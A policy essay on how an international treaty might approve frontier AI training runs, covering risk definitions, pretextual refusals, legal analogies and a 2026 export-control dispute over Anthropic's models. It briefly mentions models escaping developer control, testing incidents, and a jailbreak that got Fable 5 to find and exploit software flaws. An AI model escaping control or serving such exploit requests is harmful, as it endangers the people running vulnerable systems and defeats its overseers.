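Suppose a company in state A applies to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The treaty has adopted either the Californian or the European definition as the only ground on which the international body may refuse. The European definition would refer to the combined market of the treaty's members instead of the EU market. The company's file contains six forecasts.

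| Forecast in the file | Refusal under the SB 53 definition? | Refusal under the EU definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help in making a nerve agent | Yes | Yes |
| Help for a criminal who directs an attack on a power grid | Probably not | Yes |
| A serious chance that the model escapes its developer's control and causes a large disaster | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasive false election messages in 40 languages | No | Yes |
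| Biased ranking of loan applicants in many countries | No | Probably |
| The loss of 400,000 call-center jobs in three countries | No | Arguably |

A "yes" means only that the definition covers the forecast. Reviewers would still have to find the risk serious enough. Even so, California's wording would allow a refusal on two of the six grounds, and the European wording on at least four and perhaps all six.

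The grid attack is an odd omission from the Californian column, because it resembles the weapons case more closely than any case below it does. Job loss is the most uncertain entry in the European column. A reviewer could justify including it by citing "the society as a whole" and the recital's mention of economic security. The company would reply that the risk comes from employers' choices, not from the model's capabilities. Both readings are plausible, and a government with a struggling call-center industry would have a strong reason to prefer the reviewer's.

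Now suppose the company decides to use the model only for its own research. SB 53's definition still applies, because it covers a developer's storage and use of a model as well as its development and deployment. The European definition depends on an impact on the market, and the Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on that market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A model that never left the company could therefore fall outside the treaty, even if it had a serious chance of escaping. So the wider definition does not always allow more refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents during testing suggest that this gap would matter in practice.

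SB 53 is the better starting point for a narrow mandate, but negotiators would have to raise its victim threshold, add a cross-border condition, include cyberattacks directed by people, and name automated AI research as a separate ground for review. They would also have to state how probable the harm must be and who must prove it. The resulting definition would be reasonably certain to keep employment, advertising and speech away from the international body, but two panels could still disagree about a model that has not yet been trained.

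### What would settle the question

Governments could test a draft definition before signing anything by giving the same 40 sample applications, some based on past training runs, to separate panels of specialists from different countries. Each panel would record which grounds applied, how likely it thought the harm was and whether it would refuse the application. If the panels usually agreed on the grounds but not on the likelihood, the definition would be tight enough to protect reserved matters, and the remaining work would be on evidence and the burden of proof. If they disagreed on the grounds, the narrow view would be much weaker, because officials could read almost any criterion into the list.

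Forecasts of a model's dangerous capabilities need their own test. Developers could submit a sealed forecast before each frontier training run, and a national institute could compare it with the results after training. If the forecasts were poor over a dozen runs, approval before training would be a weak safeguard even if the risks were well defined, and a treaty would have to rely more on checks during training.

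Laws already in force will provide some evidence. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which should give a first indication of how developers interpret the statutory terms. The EU AI Office's first enforcement decisions on frontier models will show whether it uses "fundamental rights" and "society as a whole" as independent reasons to act or concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

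## Do narrow grounds prevent refusals made for hidden reasons?

Suppose a company in state A applies to train a model, and the international panel includes an official from state B, whose leading company is four months behind. B's government would like to delay the training run. The official cannot give that as a reason, so they look for one the treaty accepts. Supporters of a narrow mandate expect a short list of grounds to make such a reason much harder to find.

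### What a closed list changes

If the treaty let the panel refuse any run that harmed "the common interest", an official with a hidden motive could choose among dozens of reasons to give for a refusal. The model might eliminate jobs, use scarce electricity or favor one culture's values. Each of these is partly true of most frontier models, so nobody could prove the official wrong. A closed list of grounds would prevent the official from using such reasons.

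The official then has to claim a specific danger, for example that the model would help someone make a nerve agent. Other people can ask what evidence suggests the model will have that capability, how likely an attack is, and why the company's safeguards would not be enough.

If the company appeals, a court or arbitration panel can check whether the evidence on file supports the stated ground, without having to find out what the official was thinking. Pretexts often do badly on this test because the official picked the ground for convenience. An official who expects to lose may decide not to object at all, so a narrow list of grounds can prevent some refusals without any appeal.

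### Where a hidden motive can still go

Narrow grounds prevent refusals made for hidden reasons only if others can tell a false claim from an honest one. Honest forecasts of the risk from an untrained model might differ a hundredfold, so an official can choose the most alarming one, and nobody could show that they chose it to help a rival of the developer. The official may even believe the forecast. If a government fears both a disaster and a competitor, its own officials may not know which fear decided the vote.

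The official could also hold up the run without refusing it, by asking for more data every month or by approving it on condition that the company first install safeguards that take a year to build. A list of grounds that limited only refusals would allow both, so a narrow mandate has to cover conditions too. It also needs a deadline for decisions, because limits on grounds don't constrain a reviewer who never answers.

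Governments may also use other powers to block a company for hidden reasons. B's official cannot use A's key, but if the company needs chips or chip-making equipment from B, B's export office can withhold them under B's own law. A's government may also have a grudge against the company, and its reserved matters give it many grounds for refusal that the treaty does not restrict.

A hidden motive does not always make a refusal wrong. If a model would help someone make a nerve agent, the panel should stop it, even if one member has other reasons for wanting it stopped. The damage comes when the same member approves an equally dangerous training run by a friendly company. A list of grounds cannot prevent that, so a treaty would also need to require the panel to give reasons, recuse officials with a stake in the result and treat similar applications alike.

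### One ground of refusal for European medicines

The European Union lets national medicines regulators reject each other's decisions on only one ground. A company that wants to sell a medicine in several member states can ask one of them to assess it and the others to accept the result. Article 29 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) lets another state refuse only because of a "potential serious risk to public health", and requires it to explain its position in detail to the company and the other states. It cannot object that the medicine would take sales from a local manufacturer.

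The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) presents refusal as an option for exceptional cases. The legal definition requires a significant probability of a serious hazard, so it covers both likelihood and severity, unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk.

A disputed application for a medicine first goes to a coordination group of national regulators, which has 60 days to reach a consensus. If the group can't agree, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an opinion and the European Commission makes a binding decision. According to EMA, the disagreement can concern the medicine's efficacy, safety or quality, or the proposed product information.

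Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, counted 10,392 applications that finished between 2006 and 2013, or about 1,300 a year. Objections sent 377 of them (3.6%) to the coordination group. The group settled 272, and the other 105, about 13 a year, went to arbitration by the EMA committee, where 68 ended in approval and 37 in refusal. Counting both stages, 307 of the 377 disputed medicines were authorized.

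The researchers also sorted the disputes by the main objection.

| Main objection | Disputed applications | Ended without authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 |
| Equivalence to an existing medicine | 64 | 21 |
| Balance of benefits and risks | 83 | 8 |
| Quality or manufacturing | 38 | 3 |
| Regulatory or procedural points | 40 | 2 |
| Several categories at once | 88 | 15 |

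Thirty of the 40 procedural disputes were about the wording of the official product summary, and ten were about administrative points such as the patient leaflet. A missing warning can endanger a patient, but most disputes over wording do not look like serious risks to public health. Regulators raised them under the only ground they had, and just two of the 40 medicines failed. The narrow ground did not keep weak objections out, but the examination that followed stopped nearly all of them from blocking a medicine. (Some objecting states may still have got what they wanted, because the researchers did not count approvals for a narrower use than the company had requested.)

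The share of applications that ended in a dispute fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. The permitted ground for refusal stayed the same, so its wording cannot explain the fall. Ebbers and colleagues think companies and regulators learned what would pass. Companies also moved toward a procedure in which the states assess a medicine before any of them has authorized it. Under that procedure, 1.8% of applications ended in a dispute, compared with 8.6% when one state had already authorized the medicine.

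These figures exclude objections that succeeded early. In a survey by the researchers, 11% of applications failed before reaching the coordination group, and in 10% the company withdrew from at least one country. Only 16 of 58 companies replied, so the percentages are rough. A company that gives up on one country can still sell in the rest, and some companies probably choose countries where they expect little trouble. An AI developer, by contrast, would have only one international body to apply to.

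The EU system is also a considerably weaker comparison because false claims of danger are easier to spot for medicines than they would be for frontier AI. Generic medicines, which copy an existing product, made up 78% of the applications, and few of them could plausibly endanger public health. Almost any frontier training run raises an arguable question about weapons or cyberattacks, so a reviewer looking for a pretext would usually find one on the list of permitted grounds.

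The outcomes differ too. A medicines regulator that loses the arbitration has to accept the medicine, so its objection is not a veto. Its government can still decide whether the national health service will pay for the medicine, because EU law reserves pricing and reimbursement to national governments. A government that wanted to protect a local manufacturer could use that decision to do so.

### Water permits in the United States

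Section 401 of the US Clean Water Act comes closer to two-key approval, with the states deciding on the narrower grounds. Before a federal agency can license a project that may discharge into the country's waters, such as a dam or a pipeline, the state where the discharge starts must either certify that it will meet water quality requirements or waive its right to decide. If the state refuses to certify, the federal agency cannot issue the license. The state can also attach conditions that become part of the federal license.

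In 2017 Washington State refused to certify the Millennium terminal, which would have exported coal from the Columbia River. The state's Department of Ecology found that the company had not given reasonable assurance of meeting water quality standards. It also cited harm in nine other areas, including rail safety, road traffic, noise, air quality and tribal resources (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Water Act Section 401*, 2025). The company sued, alleging an anti-coal bias. It later went bankrupt and the parties dropped the lawsuits, so the courts never settled whether the accusation was true.

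If the rule had allowed only reasons related to water, Washington could have deleted the nine other headings and sent the same refusal. The rule would have improved the company's chances in court only if the water finding was weak.

New York was more open about its mixed reasons. In 2020 it refused to certify a gas pipeline under Raritan Bay because the company had not shown that it would meet water standards. In the refusal letter, the state also wrote that the pipeline conflicted with its climate law, but that this was not its only reason. In November 2025 the state approved a revived version of the project. Either a better application or a shift in energy politics could explain the reversal, and someone reading only the water quality file could not easily tell which.

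A reviewer can also cite missing information to hide its real reason for refusing. Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a group that campaigns for business interests, accuses New York of using section 401 as a "backdoor tactic" against the Constitution gas pipeline, which federal regulators had approved. New York refused partly because the company had not supplied full site investigations for every stream crossing. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, finding that the state could reasonably ask for the information. Both accounts may be right, since a reviewer with a hidden motive can ask for information that an honest reviewer would also want. Under the MIRI draft treaty, inspectors may withhold approval if they have inadequate access to data, and an inspector could use this ground to hide another motive.

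Congress also left the list of grounds partly open. A state may impose conditions to enforce "any other appropriate requirement of State law". In 1994 the Supreme Court relied on this wording when it let Washington require a minimum river flow to protect salmon and steelhead, because too little water can ruin a river as a fishery. That requirement was sensible, but a treaty that ended its list with a similar phrase would leave plenty of room for refusals made on a pretext.

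The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewritten the scope of the states' review three times since 2020. The 2020 rule limited it to the discharge from a pipe or another identifiable source, so a state could no longer consider whether clearing trees along a shoreline would warm the water or wash soil into it. The 2023 rule let states consider the whole project again, but only for its effects on water quality. The latest rule, which EPA (2026) announced on 2 December, narrows the review again to whether the discharge will comply. It also forbids states to ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit their applications, a practice that could restart the one-year deadline for a decision.

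EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, defended narrowing states' and tribes' water permit power by accusing some states of having "weaponized" the process to block projects for reasons unrelated to water. The new rule covers data centers as well as pipelines and power plants (Owens, 2026, *EPA Narrows States' And Tribes' Water Permit Power*). But the 2023 rule had already excluded reasons unrelated to water. The new rule mostly removes from review real effects on water that come from the rest of a project, so it gives up some protection without preventing many more pretextual refusals.

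Congress went further in a permitting bill that it passed on 1 December and sent to the president for signature. According to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026), the bill would let states refuse certification or attach conditions only on "clear and convincing evidence", a phrase the Trail Smelter tribunal also used. A high standard of proof makes pretexts harder to defend, but it also defeats honest objections when the evidence is uncertain. More than 120 organizations opposed the bill's water provisions. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, calls section 401 a key power that states and tribes use to protect their communities from pollution (*Over 120 Organizations Oppose Attacks on Clean Water Act in Permitting Bill*, 2026). Hardly any forecast of a catastrophe from a model that does not exist yet would count as clear and convincing, so the same standard in an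 AI treaty would nearly abolish the second key.

Refusals were rare even before the 2020 rule. EPA's *Economic Analysis for the Final Clean Water Act Section 401* (2023) reports that New York refused about eight of the roughly 4,000 requests it received each year, or one in 500. Oregon refused either five or eleven between 1999 and 2020, depending on which of two official letters is correct. EPA staff read 183 decisions from seven authorities and found two refusals and 176 approvals with conditions.

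EPA warns that these figures do not represent the country, and it did not use the sample when writing the rule. The figures suggest that most states do not abuse the power in ordinary cases, but they cannot show what happens in the few large projects where a state has a strong political interest. Nearly every frontier training run would be that kind of project. The number of conditions also matters, because a state can pursue a hidden purpose through what it demands in return for approval. EPA complained in 2020 that some states had demanded recreational trails or payments for unrelated improvements.

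### Nuclear power and the question of motive

US nuclear law is a harder test, because the reason for a decision can determine whether it is lawful. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls radiation safety, while the states decide economic questions, such as whether they need a new plant and what its electricity should cost. A state may therefore block a reactor because it would be a bad investment, but not because its voters fear radiation.

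In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a utility, argued that the state's real concern was safety. California replied that the waste problem made reactors a financial risk, because a plant with nowhere to put its used fuel might have to close. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted this explanation in *PG&E v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The majority said that a ban for safety reasons would have been unlawful, though two justices did not join that part of the opinion. But the Court would not look for California's true motive, partly because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. It added that a state determined to stop nuclear plants could refuse them one by one on economic grounds.

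The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different approach in *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013). Vermont had passed laws that let its legislature close the Vermont Yankee reactor by withholding approval for it to run after March 2012. The state Senate voted 26 to 4 against approval in 2010, a year before the NRC renewed the plant's licence for 20 years. The plant's owner, Entergy, sued, and the judges read the legislature's debates, in which lawmakers repeatedly raised radiation and discussed how to avoid the word "safety". They found the economic explanations unconvincing and struck the laws down. Two weeks later Entergy announced that it would close the plant anyway for financial reasons, and the reactor stopped at the end of 2014.

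Virginia has banned uranium mining since the 1980s. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine a large deposit argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which the NRC regulates. The Supreme Court ruled for Virginia by six votes to three, but the justices split three ways on motive. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of them, opposed investigating a state's motives, partly because two states with identical laws could then get different results. Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed with the outcome but not with all of that argument, and thought it was enough that federal law left mining to the states. Chief Justice Roberts and the other two dissenters thought a state should not be able to use its power over mining to deliberately regulate nuclear safety.

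Gorsuch's objection would be stronger for an international panel. Its members would answer to different governments and probably deliberate in private, so a court would have no legislative debates to read. Officials who knew about Vermont's defeat would also be careful about what they wrote. Checking whether the evidence supports the stated ground is more practical than looking for hidden reasons, though it will miss a pretext that fits the facts.

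A broad ground also makes it easier to disguise the real reason for a refusal. California's argument succeeded because "economics" covers nearly any objection to a reactor, including the cost of handling dangerous waste. A treaty that allowed refusals for "security" would have the same weakness, because a government can describe a competitor's success as a security threat. It would be much harder to describe that success as a "serious risk that the model will help someone make a biological weapon".

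### European mergers and the cost of waiting

Under the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission alone judges how most very large mergers affect competition. Article 21(4) lets national governments intervene to protect other legitimate interests. It recognizes public security, plurality of the media and prudential rules, which keep banks and insurers solvent. A government with a different reason must ask the Commission before acting. The Commission can also check how governments use the three recognized grounds.

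In April 2021 Hungary's interior minister blocked the Austrian insurer Vienna Insurance Group (VIG) from buying the Hungarian business of AEGON, a Dutch insurer, as part of an €830 million deal covering four countries. The minister used a foreign investment screening law, claiming that the sale threatened Hungary's legitimate interests. In February 2022 the Commission found that Hungary had broken Article 21. It doubted that the veto really served a legitimate interest, because VIG was an established EU insurer already operating in Hungary and the government had not explained what threat it posed.

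Hungary lost the legal argument, but by then it may already have had much of what it wanted. In December 2021, two months before the decision, VIG agreed to let the Hungarian state take 45% of the Hungarian business. The sale closed in March 2022.

Italy's case ended worse for the buyer. In November 2024 UniCredit, a large Italian bank, offered to buy another, Banco BPM. The following April the government used its national security powers to require UniCredit to stop most of its business in Russia within nine months and to bar it from reducing its ratio of loans to deposits in Italy for five years. Other conditions protected project finance and the Italian investments of Anima, a fund manager that Banco BPM was acquiring. Leaving Russia is clearly related to security. The level of domestic lending is less clearly related, and many observers suspected that the government wanted Banco BPM to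 merge with a different Italian bank.

In July 2025 an administrative court in Rome upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima but struck down the condition on project finance and the five-year term for lending. Two days later the Commission said in a preliminary view that the government's order might breach Article 21. UniCredit withdrew its offer the next week and blamed the uncertainty the order had caused. In November the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy over its use of these powers in banking, which could affect future deals but did not revive UniCredit's offer.

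The same thing had happened in Spain. In 2006 the European Commission found that Spain's conditions on a bid by the German energy company E.ON for the utility Endesa were unlawful. E.ON dropped the bid in April 2007, and the European Court of Justice ruled against Spain in March 2008.

In all three cases the Commission could test the government's reasons against the list of permitted grounds, and it found against the government or leaned that way. But the companies had to settle or leave before the ruling could help them. Ten and a half months passed between Hungary's veto and the Commission's decision. The same delay would do even more damage in frontier AI. If a rival needs only about six months to catch up, as the MIRI drafters estimate, its government might not mind losing an appeal that took ten, because the rival would already have caught up. A narrow list can expose a pretext, but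 the refusal can still achieve its purpose unless the appeal is quick.

These are well-known disputes, so they overstate how often governments abuse the power. Most mergers the Commission reviews never lead to an Article 21 case. Some governments may have dropped weak objections because they knew the Commission would examine them, but no count of dropped objections exists.

### What the home state could still do

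In both the nuclear and merger cases, governments used the powers the law had left them. California and Vermont could not regulate radiation, so they gave economic reasons, and EU governments that could not review a merger's effect on competition cited security. Two-key approval with a narrow mandate would leave the home state many more grounds for refusing a run, including staff clearance, exports, energy, labor and consumer protection, and no international panel would examine those reasons.

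Critics of US model review fear abuse of this kind. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government has taken control of frontier releases without clear authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. It cites the June export controls on Anthropic's models and a separate dispute in which the Defense Department has tried to label the company a "supply chain risk".

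Two of the article's examples are hypothetical. The government could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted partner, but not the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could restrict one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. The article also warns that officials might secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. An official could describe any of these decisions as a security matter, and without published criteria, outsiders would have difficulty disputing that.

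The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning institute that often criticizes the administration, and it gives no proof that a decision about any particular model was corrupt. It also accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its strongest criticism is of the secrecy, which prevents anyone outside the government from telling whether officials acted in June for a good reason or out of spite. The institute wants Congress to require disclosure, allow companies to go to court and perhaps give itself the power to override a restriction.

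An international list would not help with any of this, because it would not bind the home state. A supporter of a narrow mandate may accept that, because a government that unfairly stops its own company puts no foreigners at risk, and the company can turn to the country's courts and voters. It is harder to accept when a foreign developer rents a data center there, because that developer has no vote and may be the real target.

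The home state could also approve a run for a hidden reason, perhaps because the developer is a political ally or because the armed forces want the model. Limiting the grounds for refusal does not prevent this. The safeguard is the international reviewer's power to refuse, and the reviewer needs grounds broad enough to use it when the danger is real. Narrowing those grounds to stop dishonest refusals might also rule out honest ones.

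### Tests that could show whether scope matters

The mock applications that could test a definition of catastrophic risk could also test whether officials refuse on a pretext. Researchers would give panels of officials the same file in two versions that differed only in the developer's nationality. Half the panels could refuse for any reason and half only for reasons on a closed list. If officials refused companies from rival countries more often under the open rule, and the closed list removed most of the difference, that would be good evidence for a narrow mandate. If the difference stayed and officials using the list wrote "cyberattack" where others had written "jobs", the list would have little effect. The researchers would have to hide what they were measuring, since officials who knew would probably avoid showing bias.

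Section 401 decisions could show whether narrow grounds prevent refusals made for hidden reasons. EPA would first need a national record of every refusal and condition, with the state's reasons, and it has admitted that it doesn't have one. Researchers could then compare large energy projects under the 2020, 2023 and 2026 rules. If states that used to mention climate or traffic kept refusing similar projects at the same rate but now cited only water, the narrower scope would have changed their stated reasons but had little effect on their decisions.

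Disputes over European medicines could provide the most direct evidence on motive. CMDh, the coordination group for disputed applications, stopped updating its public table of disputes in November 2014, but its minutes still report them. Researchers could use the minutes to extend the count beyond 2013, and check whether each objecting state had a domestic manufacturer of a competing product. If a regulator objected mainly to medicines that competed with its own country's companies, public health alone would not easily explain the pattern.

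## Criteria that both reviewers claim: model security, export control and staff clearance

A closed list of grounds works best when each criterion belongs to one reviewer, but model-weight security, export control and staff clearance do not divide that way. Governments treat all three as national matters, yet a decision on any of them can determine how dangerous a model is to other countries or whether a foreign reviewer sees it.

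If a rival government steals the weights of a frontier model, the home state loses a commercial and military lead, and everyone else faces a model without its protections. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 safer for general use partly by adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Someone who copied the weights would get the model without the classifiers. An international panel that approved a model because of its safeguards would therefore be relying on the home state to prevent theft.

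Export law can limit who reviews a model. Under its "deemed export" rule, the United States treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when that person is in the United States. A Brazilian inspector who examined a controlled model in Texas might therefore need a license from the US Commerce Department. If the department refused, the inspector could not assess the model's safety.

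Staff clearance has a similar effect, because the officials who vet people entering a data center can also keep inspectors out. They may have good reason to, since an inspector could be a spy. But a government that can reject any inspector can also reject the ones most likely to find a problem. The sorting table above correctly rates exports and clearance as rarely catastrophic on their own, but both can prevent a review of catastrophic risks.

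Both reviewers also need the same cyber tests. Suppose evaluators find that a model can break into software used by thousands of hospitals. The home state learns of a flaw to repair and perhaps to use as a weapon, while the international panel learns that the model is dangerous. The best evidence of the danger is a description of the flaw, and anyone who obtained that description could attack hospitals that had not yet fixed it.

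### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Since April 2026, Anthropic had limited Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organizations that could use it to repair their own systems. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

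On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way round the safeguards, in Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials.

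Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in any country. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

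Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In public, officials talked mainly about the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Sacks denied that the controls were connected to an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

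Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

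The two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak exposed Mythos's special abilities or only routine work that programmers already do with weaker models. The public evidence favors Anthropic. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a defender would ask. But Anthropic ran the tests and had given Moussouris the report, and the government published no analysis to compare with Anthropic's results or her assessment.

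The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. His second letter referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" and to appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, about 18 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

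A classifier can block a request for an exploit, but it cannot detect whether the person asking works for Chinese military intelligence. The government never explained publicly how this change addressed the reason in Lutnick's first letter. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what had met the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. Officials also published no evidence that anyone had diverted the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it during the talks. The claim in the headline of Zafar (2026), *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, that the department "never explained"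 the controls goes too far, because Lutnick had given a reason, though not the evidence for it.

The legal basis is also unsettled. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries and on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use those grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). The Commerce Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), and no court ruled on the question.

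Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter, as they might with an ordinary license application, and that risk assessment was CAISI's job. A handful of officials could therefore act on a technical judgment within a day, without other departments checking it.

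In the June case, a home state used export control, normally a reserved matter, to decide the safety question of whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The same letter acted as a clearance rule, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff. Even if an international body had already approved the safeguards, the letter would have stopped the release, and under its terms the body's foreign evaluators would have needed licenses to look at the model again.

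The case is less informative about training because the directive concerned two finished models. There was also no international reviewer for the United States to obstruct. Speed may have been justified if officials sincerely believed that a hostile army could use the model that weekend. A treaty could let the home state suspend access at once in such emergencies but require it to give the international body its evidence within a few days.

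### Withholding models from Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began two days after the Mythos launch.

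Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's account of the report, a senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before US partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

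The official's explanation makes sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in software. A government that receives the model first can repair its systems first, and a leak from a partner before the repairs are done could be damaging. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so American priority leaves them exposed for longer. If the policy covered every new model, AISI's early tests of Astra also need explaining. US agencies may have finished with Astra before AISI began, or the White House may have applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed. Neither government has published the dates that would settle this.

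On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, carrying a Reuters report). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had worked with Washington to "retain access" for AISI, and said it was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). NDTV Profit reported that when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

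Nobody has shown that the White House request caused the gap in testing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic launched that model weeks before Politico's report, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. Anthropic might have been following the request, anticipating it after June, or limiting a dangerous model for its own reasons. The reversal shows that a close ally could restore access by lobbying, though a country with less influence in Washington might not have succeeded.

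The dispute shows how easily officials can interrupt a foreign review that depends on goodwill. They needed no statute, license or published order, and had no deadline for finishing their own tests. Under the June executive order, developers may give the US government access up to 30 days before a release. If American agencies used all 30 days before a foreign evaluator could start, the foreign evaluation would begin on the day of release. A treaty could fix this by letting both reviewers test at the same time, or by giving the home state a head start of perhaps ten days and delaying the release if the home state took longer.

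A dependable reviewer would need more than early copies of a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need deeper access to help developers find jailbreaks. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to certain models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside the government's evaluators. It announced no equivalent promise to other governments.

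### Guarding and checking in nuclear law

Nuclear law has long faced a similar overlap. The theft of plutonium is a security failure for the country that loses it and a danger to any city where someone might use it. Governments responded by separating two jobs.

Physical protection of nuclear material and facilities covers the fences, guards, locks and staff vetting that prevent theft and sabotage. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered civil material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended it to material and facilities within each country. The amended convention requires every party to have a protection system, laws to support it and an authority to run it. It also lists 12 principles that parties must apply as far as is reasonable and practicable. The first is that responsibility for protection within a state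 "rests entirely with that State". The IAEA publishes detailed recommendations and sends advisory teams to countries that invite them, but no international inspector can close a plant for having poorly trained guards.

Safeguards are an international responsibility. Under agreements linked to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure it and compare the results with the records. Safeguards check whether the state itself is diverting material to weapons, so its government can't sensibly be the only judge. Physical protection relies on the state to stop thieves, which governments usually want to do.

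Inspectors still need to enter buildings that governments want to keep secret. The 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which widened the IAEA's access, lets a state ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help others build weapons. The state and the agency then agree on what inspectors may see. These arrangements must still let the agency do the checks it needs to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists methods such as covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose rooms at random. One rule limits sample analysis to checking whether banned or listed chemicals are present, so inspectors learn nothing else about the product.

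States can also reject individual IAEA inspectors, in which case the agency proposes others. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Grossi, the agency's head, said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The agency's board can consider repeated refusals that impede inspections, but that takes time.

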